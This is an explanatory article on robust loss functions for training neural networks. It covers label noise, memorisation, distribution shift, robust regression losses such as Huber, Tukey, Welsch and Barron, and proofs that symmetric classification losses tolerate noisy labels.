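# Robust training losses in deep networks: outliers, label noise and distribution shift

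## Losses, outliers, wrong labels and shifted test data

A loss function expresses the mismatch between a model's prediction and the recorded answer as a single number. Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters to make the average loss over a set of examples small. Real data sets contain mistakes, such as readings from a failed sensor, misplaced decimal points, and trucks that an annotator labelled as cars. Under the most common losses, one such example can change the parameters more than a correct one does. A robust loss is designed to limit the effect of extreme or mislabelled examples on training. Statisticians developed the idea for fitting averages and lines long before deep learning. Over the past decade, researchers have applied it to image classifiers and, more recently, to language models.

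### How a loss drives training

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the *n* training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ), where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its recorded answer and f the network. For each batch of examples, the training program computes the gradient (the direction in parameter space in which the average loss rises fastest) and moves the parameters a short step in the opposite direction. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

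By the chain rule, the gradient from a single example is the slope of the loss with respect to the network's output multiplied by the slope of the output with respect to the parameters. Choosing a different loss directly changes only the first factor. An example's effect on the parameters therefore depends on how steep the loss is at that output, and an example with a very high loss contributes no gradient if the loss is flat there.

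In regression, the target is a number, and the error *r* is the prediction minus the target. Squared error is r², with slope 2r, so an example with an error of 100 pulls on the prediction 100 times as hard as one with an error of 1. Mean absolute error (MAE) uses |r|, whose slope is +1 or −1 whatever the size of the error. If a model must predict one number for the targets 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, squared error is smallest at the mean, 22, which is close to none of them, while absolute error is smallest at the median, 3.

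In classification the target is one of K classes. The network produces a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of class k is p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), where z_k is the logit for class k and the sum is over all classes. The standard loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the label in the data. If an image receives logits of 2, 1 and 0 for automobile, truck and cat, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. (A calibrated network would be right about 67% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.67.) The cross-entropy is 0.41 if the recorded label is "automobile" and 2.41 if it is "cat".

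An example's gradient weight is the size of the loss gradient with respect to the logit of its recorded label. For cross-entropy it equals 1 − p, which is 0.33 for the automobile label above and 0.91 for the cat label. Cross-entropy therefore gives the most weight to labels to which the network assigns the lowest probability, which is efficient when those labels are right but harmful when they are wrong. It is also unbounded, since −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero. Absolute error in classification equals 1 − p up to a constant factor, so it is bounded. It is also symmetric, meaning that its sum over all possible labels is the same for every prediction, and this property makes it tolerant of wrong labels.

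### Outliers and three models of label noise

An outlier in the target is a recorded value far from what the input would suggest, such as a house price with an extra zero. An outlier in the input is an extreme input with a correct target, such as a floor area in the wrong unit paired with the right price. A robust loss can limit the effect of an extreme target by limiting its slope at large errors, but it protects much less against an extreme input. In a linear model, the gradient is the slope of the loss multiplied by the input, so an input a thousand times too large still multiplies the gradient by a thousand, even if the slope cannot exceed 1.

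A wrong label differs from both because the error has no magnitude. In a data set of cats and trucks, "cat" is an ordinary label, and it is wrong only when it is paired with a picture of a truck. The only sign of the error available to the loss is the low probability that the network gives to the recorded label, but a correct label on an unusual picture also gets a low probability.

Researchers describe label noise with a transition table, which gives the probability of each recorded label for each true class. The noise rate, η, is the share of training labels that are wrong. Symmetric noise spreads the wrong labels evenly over the other classes. Under class-conditional noise, the probabilities depend on the true class, so some pairs of classes are confused often and others never. The invented figures below have the same overall noise rate, 20%, if the three classes are equally common.

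| True class | Symmetric: labelled automobile | Symmetric: labelled truck | Symmetric: labelled cat | Class-conditional: labelled automobile | Class-conditional: labelled truck | Class-conditional: labelled cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 80% | 10% | 10% | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Truck | 10% | 80% | 10% | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| Cat | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Some experimenters draw the replacement label only from the wrong classes, while others draw it from all classes, including the true one. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) point out in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* that the second method produces fewer wrong labels than its nominal rate suggests. With ten classes, a nominal rate of 40% means that 36% of the labels are wrong.

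Instance-dependent noise depends on the example itself, so no single table describes it. A blurred truck photographed from the front may be labeled "automobile" half the time, while a sharp side view almost never is. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, regard this as the best model of real annotation errors. The most direct evidence comes from *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, in which Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. When the researchers sorted the images of each true class into five clusters of similar appearance, the pattern of errors changed from cluster to cluster, and it differed from artificial class-conditional noise by far more than chance would explain.

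Human labeling errors can reduce accuracy more than artificial ones. A network trained with cross-entropy on the noisiest set of human labels reached 77.7% on clean test images. When Wei and colleagues replaced the human errors with artificial ones that had the same average transition table, it scored 9 points higher. On the 100-class version of the data, the gap was only 1.2 points. Most theorems about robust losses assume symmetric or class-conditional noise, and most early experiments used it, so their results may overstate how well a method works on human labels.

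CIFAR-10N contains labels from three workers for each CIFAR-10 image and comes in several versions. Taking the majority vote leaves 9% of the labels wrong, while using a single worker's labels leaves 17% to 18% wrong. A deliberately hard version uses a wrong label wherever at least one worker gave one, so 40% of its labels are wrong. CIFAR-100N, which has 100 finer classes and one worker per image, also has 40% wrong labels, even though it doesn't select for them. For Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs from shopping websites, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report a noise rate of 38% among the images that have both a noisy and a clean label.

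Some of these errors are debatable. Wei and colleagues found CIFAR-100 pictures of a man holding a flatfish that are officially labelled "flatfish" but that annotators tended to label "man".

### Networks can fit random labels, but usually learn patterns first

Wrong labels do harm mainly because networks can fit them. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that large networks do so easily. They replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one and trained standard image networks without changing the settings. One network reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.8% on the test set, about the same as guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network matched 95.2% of the random labels. Memorisation means fitting individual training labels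 in this way, without learning a pattern that explains them.

Networks can fit random labels, which is hard to reconcile with the classical explanation of why they do well on new data. Under that explanation, a successful network in effect chooses from a small set of simple functions, but such a set could not fit random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still presents this as a puzzle for theories of generalisation. In practice, a training loss near zero is no evidence that the labels were correct.

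The order in which a network fits its examples can help limit the harm from wrong labels. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after randomising between 20% and 80% of the labels. Accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the networks reached high accuracy on the noisy training labels, and then validation accuracy fell. The networks learned simple, general patterns first and fitted the noise afterwards.

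Baygorrea and Gomes measured the two phases in a small network trained on MNIST with 40% of the training labels wrong. After five epochs, the network assigned 95.7% of the mislabelled training images to their true class. Test accuracy peaked at 96.5% at about the same time. After 200 epochs, the network reproduced 98% of the wrong labels, and test accuracy had dropped to 65.9%. Even with 80% of the labels wrong, test accuracy briefly reached 86%. This is possible because, under symmetric noise over ten classes, 20% of the images of a "7" still carry the right label, while only about 9% carry each wrong one.

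Small language models can also learn the correct rule before they memorise wrong labels. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained one from scratch on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of them with false answers, and scored the first digit of each sum. By step 4,000 the model gave the correct digit on nearly all the falsified sums. It started to learn the false answers only after step 5,000. Accuracy on new sums stayed near perfect even when the model had memorised all the false answers, so memorising wrong labels need not ruin a model, at least when the noise rate is low and the task has an exact rule.

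Networks often fit correct labels before wrong ones, but not always. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 and found that accuracy on the wrong labels rose earlier than accuracy on the correct ones. They found the same on MNIST. In both experiments they computed each update from the entire training set, whereas most training uses small batches. They suggest that a wrongly labelled example can then influence the weights more than a correctly labelled one.

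A robust loss can help when a network learns general patterns before it memorizes wrong labels. Early in training, the network gives the true class of a mislabelled image a high probability and the recorded label a low probability, p. Cross-entropy then has a gradient weight close to 1, its maximum, and training continues to raise p until the network fits the wrong label. With a loss whose gradient weight is small at low p, the wrong label would have little effect.

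### Shifted test data

So far the test images have come from the same source as the training images. Accuracy on such data is called in-distribution (ID) accuracy. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is tested or used on. Accuracy on shifted test data is called out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. The experiments on robust losses involve several kinds of shift.

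Image corruption is the easiest shift in test data to produce. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 types of damage, including noise, blur, fog and heavy JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. They also made a CIFAR-10 version, CIFAR-10-C. The test measures average performance over ordinary damage, so it is weak evidence of robustness to adversarial attacks, in which someone searches for the small change that fools a particular model. Its usual score, mean corruption error, divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network. ResNet-50's score of 76.7 therefore means that its error rate was roughly three quarters of AlexNet's, not that it misclassified 76.7% of the images.

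When group proportions change, groups that were rare in training become common or matter more, though the kinds of input stay the same. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds data set by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. Waterbirds mostly appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Ordinary training gave 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the group where the model did worst, a measure called worst-group accuracy. The average hides this failure, particularly when it weights each group by its share of the training data, as in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025). Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) addresses the problem by training for the worst case over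 a set of possible test distributions.

New domains are sources absent from the training data, such as another hospital or camera. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten data sets with shifts that arise in practice. In one of them, a network learns to detect tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals. It scored 93.2% on new slides from those hospitals and 70.3% on slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Some of that gap could reflect harder slides at the new hospital, since the two scores come from different test images. Koh and colleagues also warn that robustness to one shift may not carry over to another. For example, a model that withstands image corruptions can still fail on images from a different data set.

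A training loss is computed only on training examples, so robustness to errors in those examples does not guarantee better accuracy on shifted test data. The usual experiment tests only robustness to errors, by training on noisy labels and measuring ID accuracy on clean ones. Otstot, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *AUGLOSS*, drew this distinction and observed that most earlier work had treated only one problem at a time, leaving it unclear whether methods that resist label noise also work under a shift. A network that has memorised fewer wrong labels may have learned patterns that hold better at a new hospital, but a loss that gives little weight to badly fitted examples may also give little weight to the 56 waterbirds on land, whose labels are correct.

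## How regression losses limit the pull of extreme errors

Absolute error limits the pull of an extreme target because its slope is constant. The slope of the Huber loss grows at first and then levels off, while the slopes of the Tukey and Welsch losses fall back to zero.

### Slopes that grow, level off or vanish

The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. For an error r and threshold δ, it equals ½r² when |r| ≤ δ and δ|r| − ½δ² otherwise. Its slope is therefore r inside the threshold and ±δ outside it. For easier comparison, squared error appears here as ½r², so its slope is r instead of 2r.

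Tukey's biweight loss has a slope of r(1 − r²/c²)² for errors up to a cutoff c and zero beyond it. The Welsch loss, c²(1 − exp(−r²/2c²)), has a slope of r·exp(−r²/2c²), which rises until r = c and then quickly approaches zero. Both losses are bounded. The table uses δ = 2 for Huber, c = 4.685 for Tukey and c = 2 for Welsch.

| Loss | Slope at r = 1 | Slope at r = 10 | Slope at r = 100 | Upper limit of the loss |
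|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (½r²) | 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| Absolute error | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Huber | 1 | 2 | 2 | none |
| Tukey | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Welsch | 0.88 | 0.00004 | 0 | 4 |

Suppose a model must predict a single number for the targets 1, 2, 3, 7 and 100. The mean, 22.6, minimises squared error, and the median, 3, minimises absolute error. The Huber estimate, 3.5, is the point at which the errors sum to zero after each is clipped to the range from −2 to 2. Subtracting 3.5 from the targets gives errors of −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 3.5 and 96.5, which clipping changes to −2, −1.5, −0.5, 2 and 2. If the last target were 1,000, the mean would rise to 202.6, but the median and the Huber estimate would not change.

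The Welsch loss gives about 2.1 because the 7 has almost as little effect as the 100, which is a drawback if the 7 is correct. The Welsch loss also has a second, worse minimum at 100, where the other four targets are so far away that they exert almost no pull, so gradient descent that starts there stays there. Squared error, absolute error and the Huber loss are convex, so they have no such minima when the model is a single number or a linear function.

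The threshold also affects the estimate. With δ = 4, the Huber estimate is 4.25. Statisticians usually set the threshold relative to the spread of ordinary errors, at 1.345 standard deviations for Huber and 4.685 for Tukey. If the errors are normally distributed, both estimators with these settings need about 5% more data than the mean for the same precision, while the median needs about 57% more. In *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (first published in 1964), Huber (1992) presented estimators between the mean and the median and proved that they are, in a precise sense, the most robust ones for normal data with some contamination.

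### The influence function and the breakdown point

Two measures of robustness go back largely to the work of the statistician Frank Hampel in the late 1960s. The influence function describes what a tiny amount of contamination does. Let T(F) be the estimate for data with distribution F, and move a small share ε of the data to a single value t. The influence of t is the resulting change in the estimate, divided by ε, as ε shrinks to zero:

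IF(t) = lim [T((1 − ε)F + εΔ_t) − T(F)] / ε,

where Δ_t is a distribution with all its mass at t. For the mean, this is simply t minus the mean, so moving 1% of the data to a value 1,000 above the mean raises the mean by 10. When an estimate of a single number comes from minimising a loss, its influence function is proportional to the slope of that loss. Influence is therefore unbounded under squared error and bounded under absolute error and Huber. Under Tukey and Welsch it returns to zero, and statisticians call such estimators redescending.

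The breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that must be replaced with arbitrary values to push an estimate arbitrarily far. One bad value is enough for the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/n, which tends to zero as the data set grows. The median and the Huber estimate both have a breakdown point of one half. In the example with five targets, two bad values pull on the Huber estimate with a combined force of at most 4, and the three good ones can pull back with up to 6. Three bad values can pull with up to 6, and the two good ones can pull back with at most 4. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025), citing a 1983 result by Donoho and Huber, notes that one half is the maximum for any estimator that shifts by the same amount as the data when every value shifts equally.

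The Huber loss limits each outlier's pull, but the pulls add up when many outliers lie on the same side, so an estimate can be badly wrong without breaking down. *Alternate loss functions and regression models that achieve robustness to outliers* (2026) used the Huber loss to fit a line to 1,000 ordinary points and a cluster of 500 outliers. The line's slope was off by 23% and its intercept by 94%.

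In regression, an extreme input can increase a bad example's pull on the fit. Take a linear model y = wx, with 100 correct examples at x = 1 and y = 2, and one bad example at x = 1,000 and y = 0. Under absolute error, the correct examples pull w towards 2 with a total force of 100, while the bad one pulls it towards 0 with a force of 1,000. The best fit is therefore w = 0, which is wrong for all 100 correct examples. Statisticians call a point with such an extreme input a leverage point. Because of these points, the breakdown point of linear regression with a convex loss is only 1/n, a result that *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (2015) reviews. The Welsch loss with c = 2 gives w = 2 here, because the bad example then has an error of 2,000, where the slope of the loss is practically zero. For linear models, *Robust Regression under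 Adversarial Contamination* (2024) proves that the Welsch estimator is minimax optimal under heavy-tailed noise and outliers, meaning that no other estimator has a better worst-case guarantee of the same kind.

### The mean and the median answer different questions

Replacing squared error with absolute error also changes what the model estimates. For a given input, let y be the target and m the prediction. The average of (y − m)² is smallest when m is the mean of the possible targets. The average of |y − m| has a slope in m equal to the probability that y lies below m minus the probability that it lies above, so it is smallest at the median, where the slope is zero. A network trained with absolute error therefore estimates the conditional median, the median target for each input. If the errors are symmetric around the right answer, the mean and median are the same.

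The mean and median can be far apart on skewed data even when every record is correct. Suppose 90% of insurance policies cost the insurer nothing in a year and 10% cost $5,000. The mean cost is $500 and the median is zero. A model trained with absolute error would predict the median, so an insurer that based its premiums on that model would not collect enough to pay its claims. Minimizing the Huber loss with a threshold of $900 gives a prediction of $100, which is neither the mean nor the median and changes with the threshold. As in classification, the loss treats a mistaken target the same way as a rare but correct one.

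In theory, squared error tolerates outliers that average out to zero, because they do not change the conditional mean, as *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out. But the outliers cancel out only with a lot of data. A single error of 1,000 among 100 readings still moves their mean by 10.

### Barron's general loss

Barron (2017), in *A General and Adaptive Robust Loss Function*, combined many of these losses into one formula with a shape parameter α and a scale c:

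ρ(r, α, c) = (|α − 2|/α) · [((r/c)²/|α − 2| + 1)^(α/2) − 1].

The formula is undefined at α = 2 and α = 0, so Barron defines the loss there by its limits. Errors smaller than c have roughly the same effect for every α, while larger errors have less pull as α decreases. The slopes below are for c = 1.

| α | Equivalent loss | Slope at r = 1 | Slope at r = 10 | Slope at r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
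| 2 | Squared error | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | Smoothed version of Huber | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | Cauchy | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| −2 | Geman–McClure | 0.64 | 0.015 | 0.00002 |
| −∞ | Welsch | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

The slope of the Cauchy loss, log(½(r/c)² + 1), falls to zero for large errors, but so slowly that the loss still grows without limit. Barron's loss is bounded only when α is negative. Barron also interprets α as a choice among averages: α = 2 gives the mean, α = 1 something close to the median, and α = −∞ a local mode, a value around which the targets cluster.

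A network can learn α during training if the loss is treated as the negative logarithm of a probability density, as Barron does. Minimising ρ directly would push α as low as possible, because lowering α never increases the loss on any example. Since a density must integrate to one, lowering α under Barron's method reduces the loss for large errors but raises it for small ones, and training has to balance the two. This works only for α ≥ 0, because the integral is infinite for negative values, so the learned version excludes the bounded losses in the family.

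Barron tested the learned version on a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, using photographs of faces. Using a separate α for each output raised the model's score for predicting held-out images (higher is better) from 31,505 under a normal distribution to 36,316. Student's t-distribution, an older family that can also adapt to heavy tails, scored slightly higher, at 36,373. The experiment used a wavelet representation of the images, in which large values are common and correct, so it shows that the learned version fits heavy-tailed data better but doesn't show that it resists corrupted targets.

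Barron's loss is still in use, for example in *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Outlier-Robust Nonlinear Moving Horizon Estimation using Adaptive Loss Functions* (2026) objects that α has no lower limit and that the formula is discontinuous at α = 0, which hinders gradient-based tuning. The second objection applies to the formula as written above, but not to Barron's full definition, which uses the Cauchy loss at α = 0.

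### Deep networks can still fit the outliers

In the example with five targets, the target of 100 could not determine the prediction because the other four pulled the same prediction the other way. A flexible network can raise its output at one input while barely changing it elsewhere, so this opposition may be weak. All the losses above are zero when the prediction equals the target, even if the target is wrong, so a network that passes through every training point minimises all of them. Under absolute error, an outlier keeps pulling with the same force until the network fits it. A redescending loss can prevent the network from fitting the outlier if the error stays large enough to keep the loss's slope near zero.

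Some theory supports training networks with the Huber loss. *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) proves that even with heavy-tailed noise, large estimation errors are about as rare as they would be under a normal distribution, whatever the Huber threshold. An earlier guarantee required the threshold to be small relative to the sample size, adjusted for the network's complexity. However, heavy-tailed noise is a milder problem than a block of targets that are all wrong in the same direction.

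In *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, Ghosh and Jana (2026) tested the losses on contaminated targets. They generated 1,000 data sets for each of seven known functions, replaced the noise in 0% to 30% of the training examples with much larger errors, and measured squared error on uncontaminated test data. Their own loss has the form of a Welsch loss with c = σ/√β, where σ is the estimated spread of ordinary errors and a larger β makes the loss more robust. Training alternates between updating the network and re-estimating σ.

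Three of the functions are especially informative. The first is a wavy curve with one input and 800 training points, and the second has seven inputs and 200 points. In both, the contamination affects only the targets. The third has two inputs and 200 points, and here Ghosh and Jana also replaced the inputs of the contaminated examples with values drawn from a range ten times as wide. The table gives the average test error with clean training data and with 30% contamination.

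| Loss | Wavy curve: clean | Wavy curve: 30% | Seven inputs: clean | Seven inputs: 30% | Unusual inputs: clean | Unusual inputs: 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.013 | 0.410 | 2.78 | 23.31 | 0.005 | 0.230 |
| Absolute error | 0.014 | 0.026 | 2.12 | 14.41 | 0.005 | 0.220 |
| Huber | 0.013 | 0.067 | 2.24 | 16.59 | 0.004 | 0.224 |
| Tukey | 0.013 | 0.018 | 13.67 | 7.17 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
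| Welsch type, β = 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.315 | 2.55 | 19.21 | 0.004 | 0.091 |
| Welsch type, β = 0.3 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 2.16 | 3.10 | 0.005 | 0.008 |

On the wavy curve, absolute error removed most of the damage. It helped much less on the function with seven inputs, where the test error was still almost seven times as high as with clean data. The networks had probably fitted many of the outliers. With 30% contamination, the network passed almost exactly through most of its training points, including their noise. The training error under absolute error was only 0.025 after leaving out the worst-fitted 30% of examples, although the ordinary noise alone had a variance of 1.

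The difference probably arises because an outlier among the wavy curve's 800 points on a line has close neighbours with conflicting values, while an outlier among the seven-input function's 200 points, spread over seven dimensions, usually does not. The number of parameters does not explain the difference, since the network for the wavy curve had more parameters per example (10,351 for 800 examples) than the network for the seven-input function (2,011 for 200).

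The network trained with the Tukey loss learned very little even on clean data with seven inputs. Its test error was 13.67, while always predicting zero would give about 14.5. This may be because a new network makes large errors on correct examples too, and errors beyond the cutoff contribute no gradient. The Welsch-type method begins with a scale based on the spread of the network's initial errors, which probably helped it avoid this problem.

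Ghosh and Jana also prove that their method has a breakdown point of one half for 0 < β ≤ 1. Yet β = 0.1 did little better than squared error on the wavy curve with 30% contamination. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to the exact minimum of the loss, whereas training is only guaranteed to converge to a point where the gradient is zero. The theorem also guarantees only that the predictions stay finite as the outliers move off to infinity, so errors can still be large when the outliers are at a moderate distance.

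The advantage of robust losses was smaller on real data. In predicting concrete strength, the test error was 14.0 with squared-error loss, 11.6 with absolute-error loss and 10.9 with the best setting of the Welsch-type loss. These figures exclude the largest 20% of test errors, which favours methods that give little weight to hard examples.

### Unusual inputs

The last two columns of the table show that a bounded slope helps little when the inputs are extreme too. With 30% contamination, absolute error and Huber did about as badly as squared error. As in a linear model, an extreme input can make the output very sensitive to the parameters. The gradient is the loss slope multiplied by this sensitivity, so it can be large even when the slope is bounded. The redescending losses did much better because the bad examples also had extreme targets, around 10, while the true function stayed far below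 that. They would offer less protection against an extreme input with a plausible but wrong target, because the error would be small and these losses reduce the slope only for large errors.

Ghosh and Jana's theory has the same limit. They prove that the influence of a bad target is bounded for a fixed set of inputs, but to extend the result to arbitrary inputs, they must assume that the network's sensitivity to its parameters is bounded.

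### Symmetric losses for regression

Another approach is to choose a loss whose best predictor stays the same when some targets are randomly replaced. In classification, symmetric losses have this property when the noise is symmetric. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) extends the idea to regression. It assumes that, with a fixed probability p below 1, a random draw from a density q_x(y) replaces the true target. The density may depend on the input x, but for a given input the draw cannot depend on the true target. A misplaced decimal point violates this assumption because the resulting value depends on the true target.

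In this noise model, each label is replaced with probability p by a draw from a density q_x, which may depend on the input x. A loss ℓ is symmetric with respect to q_x if its average over that density, ∫ q_x(y) ℓ(h(x), y) dy, is the same constant for every prediction h(x). The expected loss on the corrupted data is then p times that constant plus (1 − p) times the expected loss on clean data, so the same h minimizes both, even if p is 0.9.

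Subtracting a loss's average over the replacement density makes the loss symmetric, but requires some knowledge of that density. If the replacements are uniform between −I and I, squared error becomes equivalent to −zy, where z is the prediction and y the recorded target. Its slope in z is −y whatever the prediction, so a target of 100 still pulls 100 times as hard as a target of 1. The loss also falls without limit as z grows in magnitude with the same sign as y. If the average target is 3 for one input and 5 for another, minimising the loss sends both predictions to infinity unless a penalty on the parameters keeps them finite. The theorem guarantees that the corruption doesn't move the minimum, but the minimum may still not be a useful prediction.

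A symmetric loss built from the Huber loss limits the pull of extreme targets. Lemire Paquin and colleagues show that this loss is approximately −χ(y)z when the prediction z is near zero and replacement targets are drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. Here χ(y) is the target y clipped to the range from −δ to δ. They tested their symmetric losses only on classification.

They also prove that if the replacement density is positive everywhere, a smooth, convex, symmetric regression loss must be linear in the prediction. Symmetry requires the loss's curvature to average to zero over the density, and a convex loss has no negative curvature to offset any positive curvature. The proof doesn't cover absolute error, which is not smooth, but absolute error is not symmetric in regression either, although it is in classification. If the replacements are uniform between −10 and 10, the average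 absolute error is 5 for a prediction of 0 and 10 for a prediction of 10.

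## Why some classification losses tolerate wrong labels

In regression, randomly replacing targets leaves the best predictor unchanged if the loss averages to a constant over the replacements. Symmetric label noise replaces a label with any of the other K − 1 labels, each equally likely, and the corresponding condition is that the loss summed over all K labels is constant. The classification version of absolute error, 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of the given label, satisfies this condition.

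### The symmetry condition

A loss L is symmetric if its values over all K possible labels add up to the same constant C, whatever the model f predicts for the input x:

L(f(x), 1) + L(f(x), 2) + … + L(f(x), K) = C.

The loss 1 − p sums to K − 1 over the K classes, because the probabilities add up to 1. The earlier network gives automobile, truck and cat probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so its losses for the three possible labels are 0.33, 0.76 and 0.91, which total 2. The total would still be 2 if the network gave each class one third. Under cross-entropy, the totals for these two predictions are 4.22 and 3.30, and the total grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. The total for squared error on the probabilities also varies with the prediction, but only between K − 1 and 2K − 2.

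*Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (Manwani and Sastry, 2011) defined noise tolerance, the property that symmetry is meant to guarantee. A loss is noise-tolerant if minimising its expected value on noisy data gives a classifier as accurate on clean data as minimising it on clean data would. The paper showed that the 0–1 loss, which counts errors, is tolerant to symmetric noise with two classes. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) extended this result to all symmetric losses for two classes, and *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) extended it to any number of classes.

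### The proof for symmetric noise

The clean risk R(f) is the expected loss of a classifier f when every label is correct. The noisy risk R_η(f) is its expected loss when a share η of the labels is wrong. Let x be an input with true label y.

1. The recorded label is y with probability 1 − η and each of the other labels with probability η/(K − 1). The expected loss is therefore (1 − η)·L(f(x), y) + η/(K − 1) · Σ_{k≠y} L(f(x), k).
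2. Because the loss is symmetric, the sum over the wrong labels equals C − L(f(x), y).
3. Substituting this and collecting terms gives (1 − ηK/(K − 1))·L(f(x), y) + ηC/(K − 1).
4. Averaging over all inputs gives R_η(f) = (1 − ηK/(K − 1))·R(f) + ηC/(K − 1).

The last term is the same for every classifier. If η is below (K − 1)/K, the factor in front of R(f) is positive, so the classifier with the lowest clean risk also has the lowest noisy risk.

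With ten classes, 40% of labels wrong and the loss 1 − p, the factor multiplying the clean risk R(f) is 1 − 4/9 = 5/9, and the noisy risk is 0.4 + (5/9)·R(f). A classifier with a clean risk of 0.09 has a noisy risk of 0.45, and one with a clean risk of 0.18 has a noisy risk of 0.50. The noise narrows the gap between them but keeps their order. At 80% noise the factor is 1/9. At 90% it is zero, because every label is then equally likely whatever the true class. The proof doesn't require knowing the noise rate η or assuming anything about the model or the data.

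For cross-entropy, step 2 fails. The sum over all labels depends on the prediction and becomes very large when any class gets a probability near zero, so the noisy risk penalises confident predictions. The true class can still rank first. For a single input with 40% symmetric noise, the prediction that minimises expected cross-entropy gives 0.6 to the true class and about 0.044 to each of the others. More generally, van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, prove for two classes that if the model can represent every function, symmetric noise is harmless under any loss whose minimiser picks the more probable class. A symmetric loss has the advantage that its guarantee also holds for models that cannot represent every function.

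### Noise that depends on the class or the input

Under class-conditional noise, some wrong labels are more likely than others, so the sum in step 1 has unequal weights and symmetry no longer simplifies it. Ghosh and colleagues use symmetry to rewrite the loss on the true label instead. The noisy risk then equals a constant minus the average of

Σ_{k≠y} (1 − η_y − η_{yk})·L(f(x), k),

where η_y is the share of class y with a wrong label and η_{yk} the share labelled k. If the correct label is more common in each class than any single wrong one, every bracket is positive, so lowering the noisy risk means raising the losses on the wrong labels. For 1 − p, none of these losses can exceed 1. A classifier with zero clean risk gives every wrong label a probability of zero, so all of them reach 1 at once, and it minimises the noisy risk too.

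The argument fails if no available classifier has zero clean risk. In the earlier class-conditional table, annotators label 30% of automobiles as trucks but never mislabel a cat. Suppose a network cannot tell apart a group of blurred pictures, of which 55% show automobiles and 45% show cats. With clean labels, its best answer is "automobile". The recorded labels are 38.5% automobile, 16.5% truck and 45% cat, so minimising 1 − p on them gives "cat".

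A similar condition applies when the noise rate η_x depends on the input but the wrong labels are still spread evenly over the other classes. The noisy risk is then a constant plus the average of (1 − η_x·K/(K − 1))·L(f(x), y), so inputs that annotators mislabel more often get less weight. A classifier with zero loss everywhere is optimal under any such weights. Ghosh and colleagues prove that if the lowest achievable clean risk is ρ > 0, minimising the noisy risk yields a clean risk of at most ρ/(1 − η_max·K/(K − 1)), where η_max is the highest noise rate at any input. With ten classes, this bound is 1.8ρ when η_max is 40% and 9ρ when it is 80%.

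Manwani and Sastry give an example in which input-dependent noise changes the best classifier. A parabola separates 16 points into two classes, but the classifier must be a straight line, and the best line misclassifies two points. They set the noise rate at 12.5% for one of those two points and at 40% for three others. With two classes, misclassifying a point with noise rate η_x raises the expected number of errors on the noisy labels by 1 − 2η_x, which is 0.75 for the first point and 0.2 for each of the other three. A line that gets the first point right and those three wrong therefore has a lower noisy risk than the original line, although it makes four errors on the clean data instead of two.

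They also point out that the zero-risk condition may be less restrictive than it looks. If the "clean" label of an input is defined as its most probable class, the ideal classifier makes no errors by definition, and genuine ambiguity counts as label noise. The model must still be able to represent that ideal classifier, which it cannot do in the examples of the blurred pictures and the straight lines.

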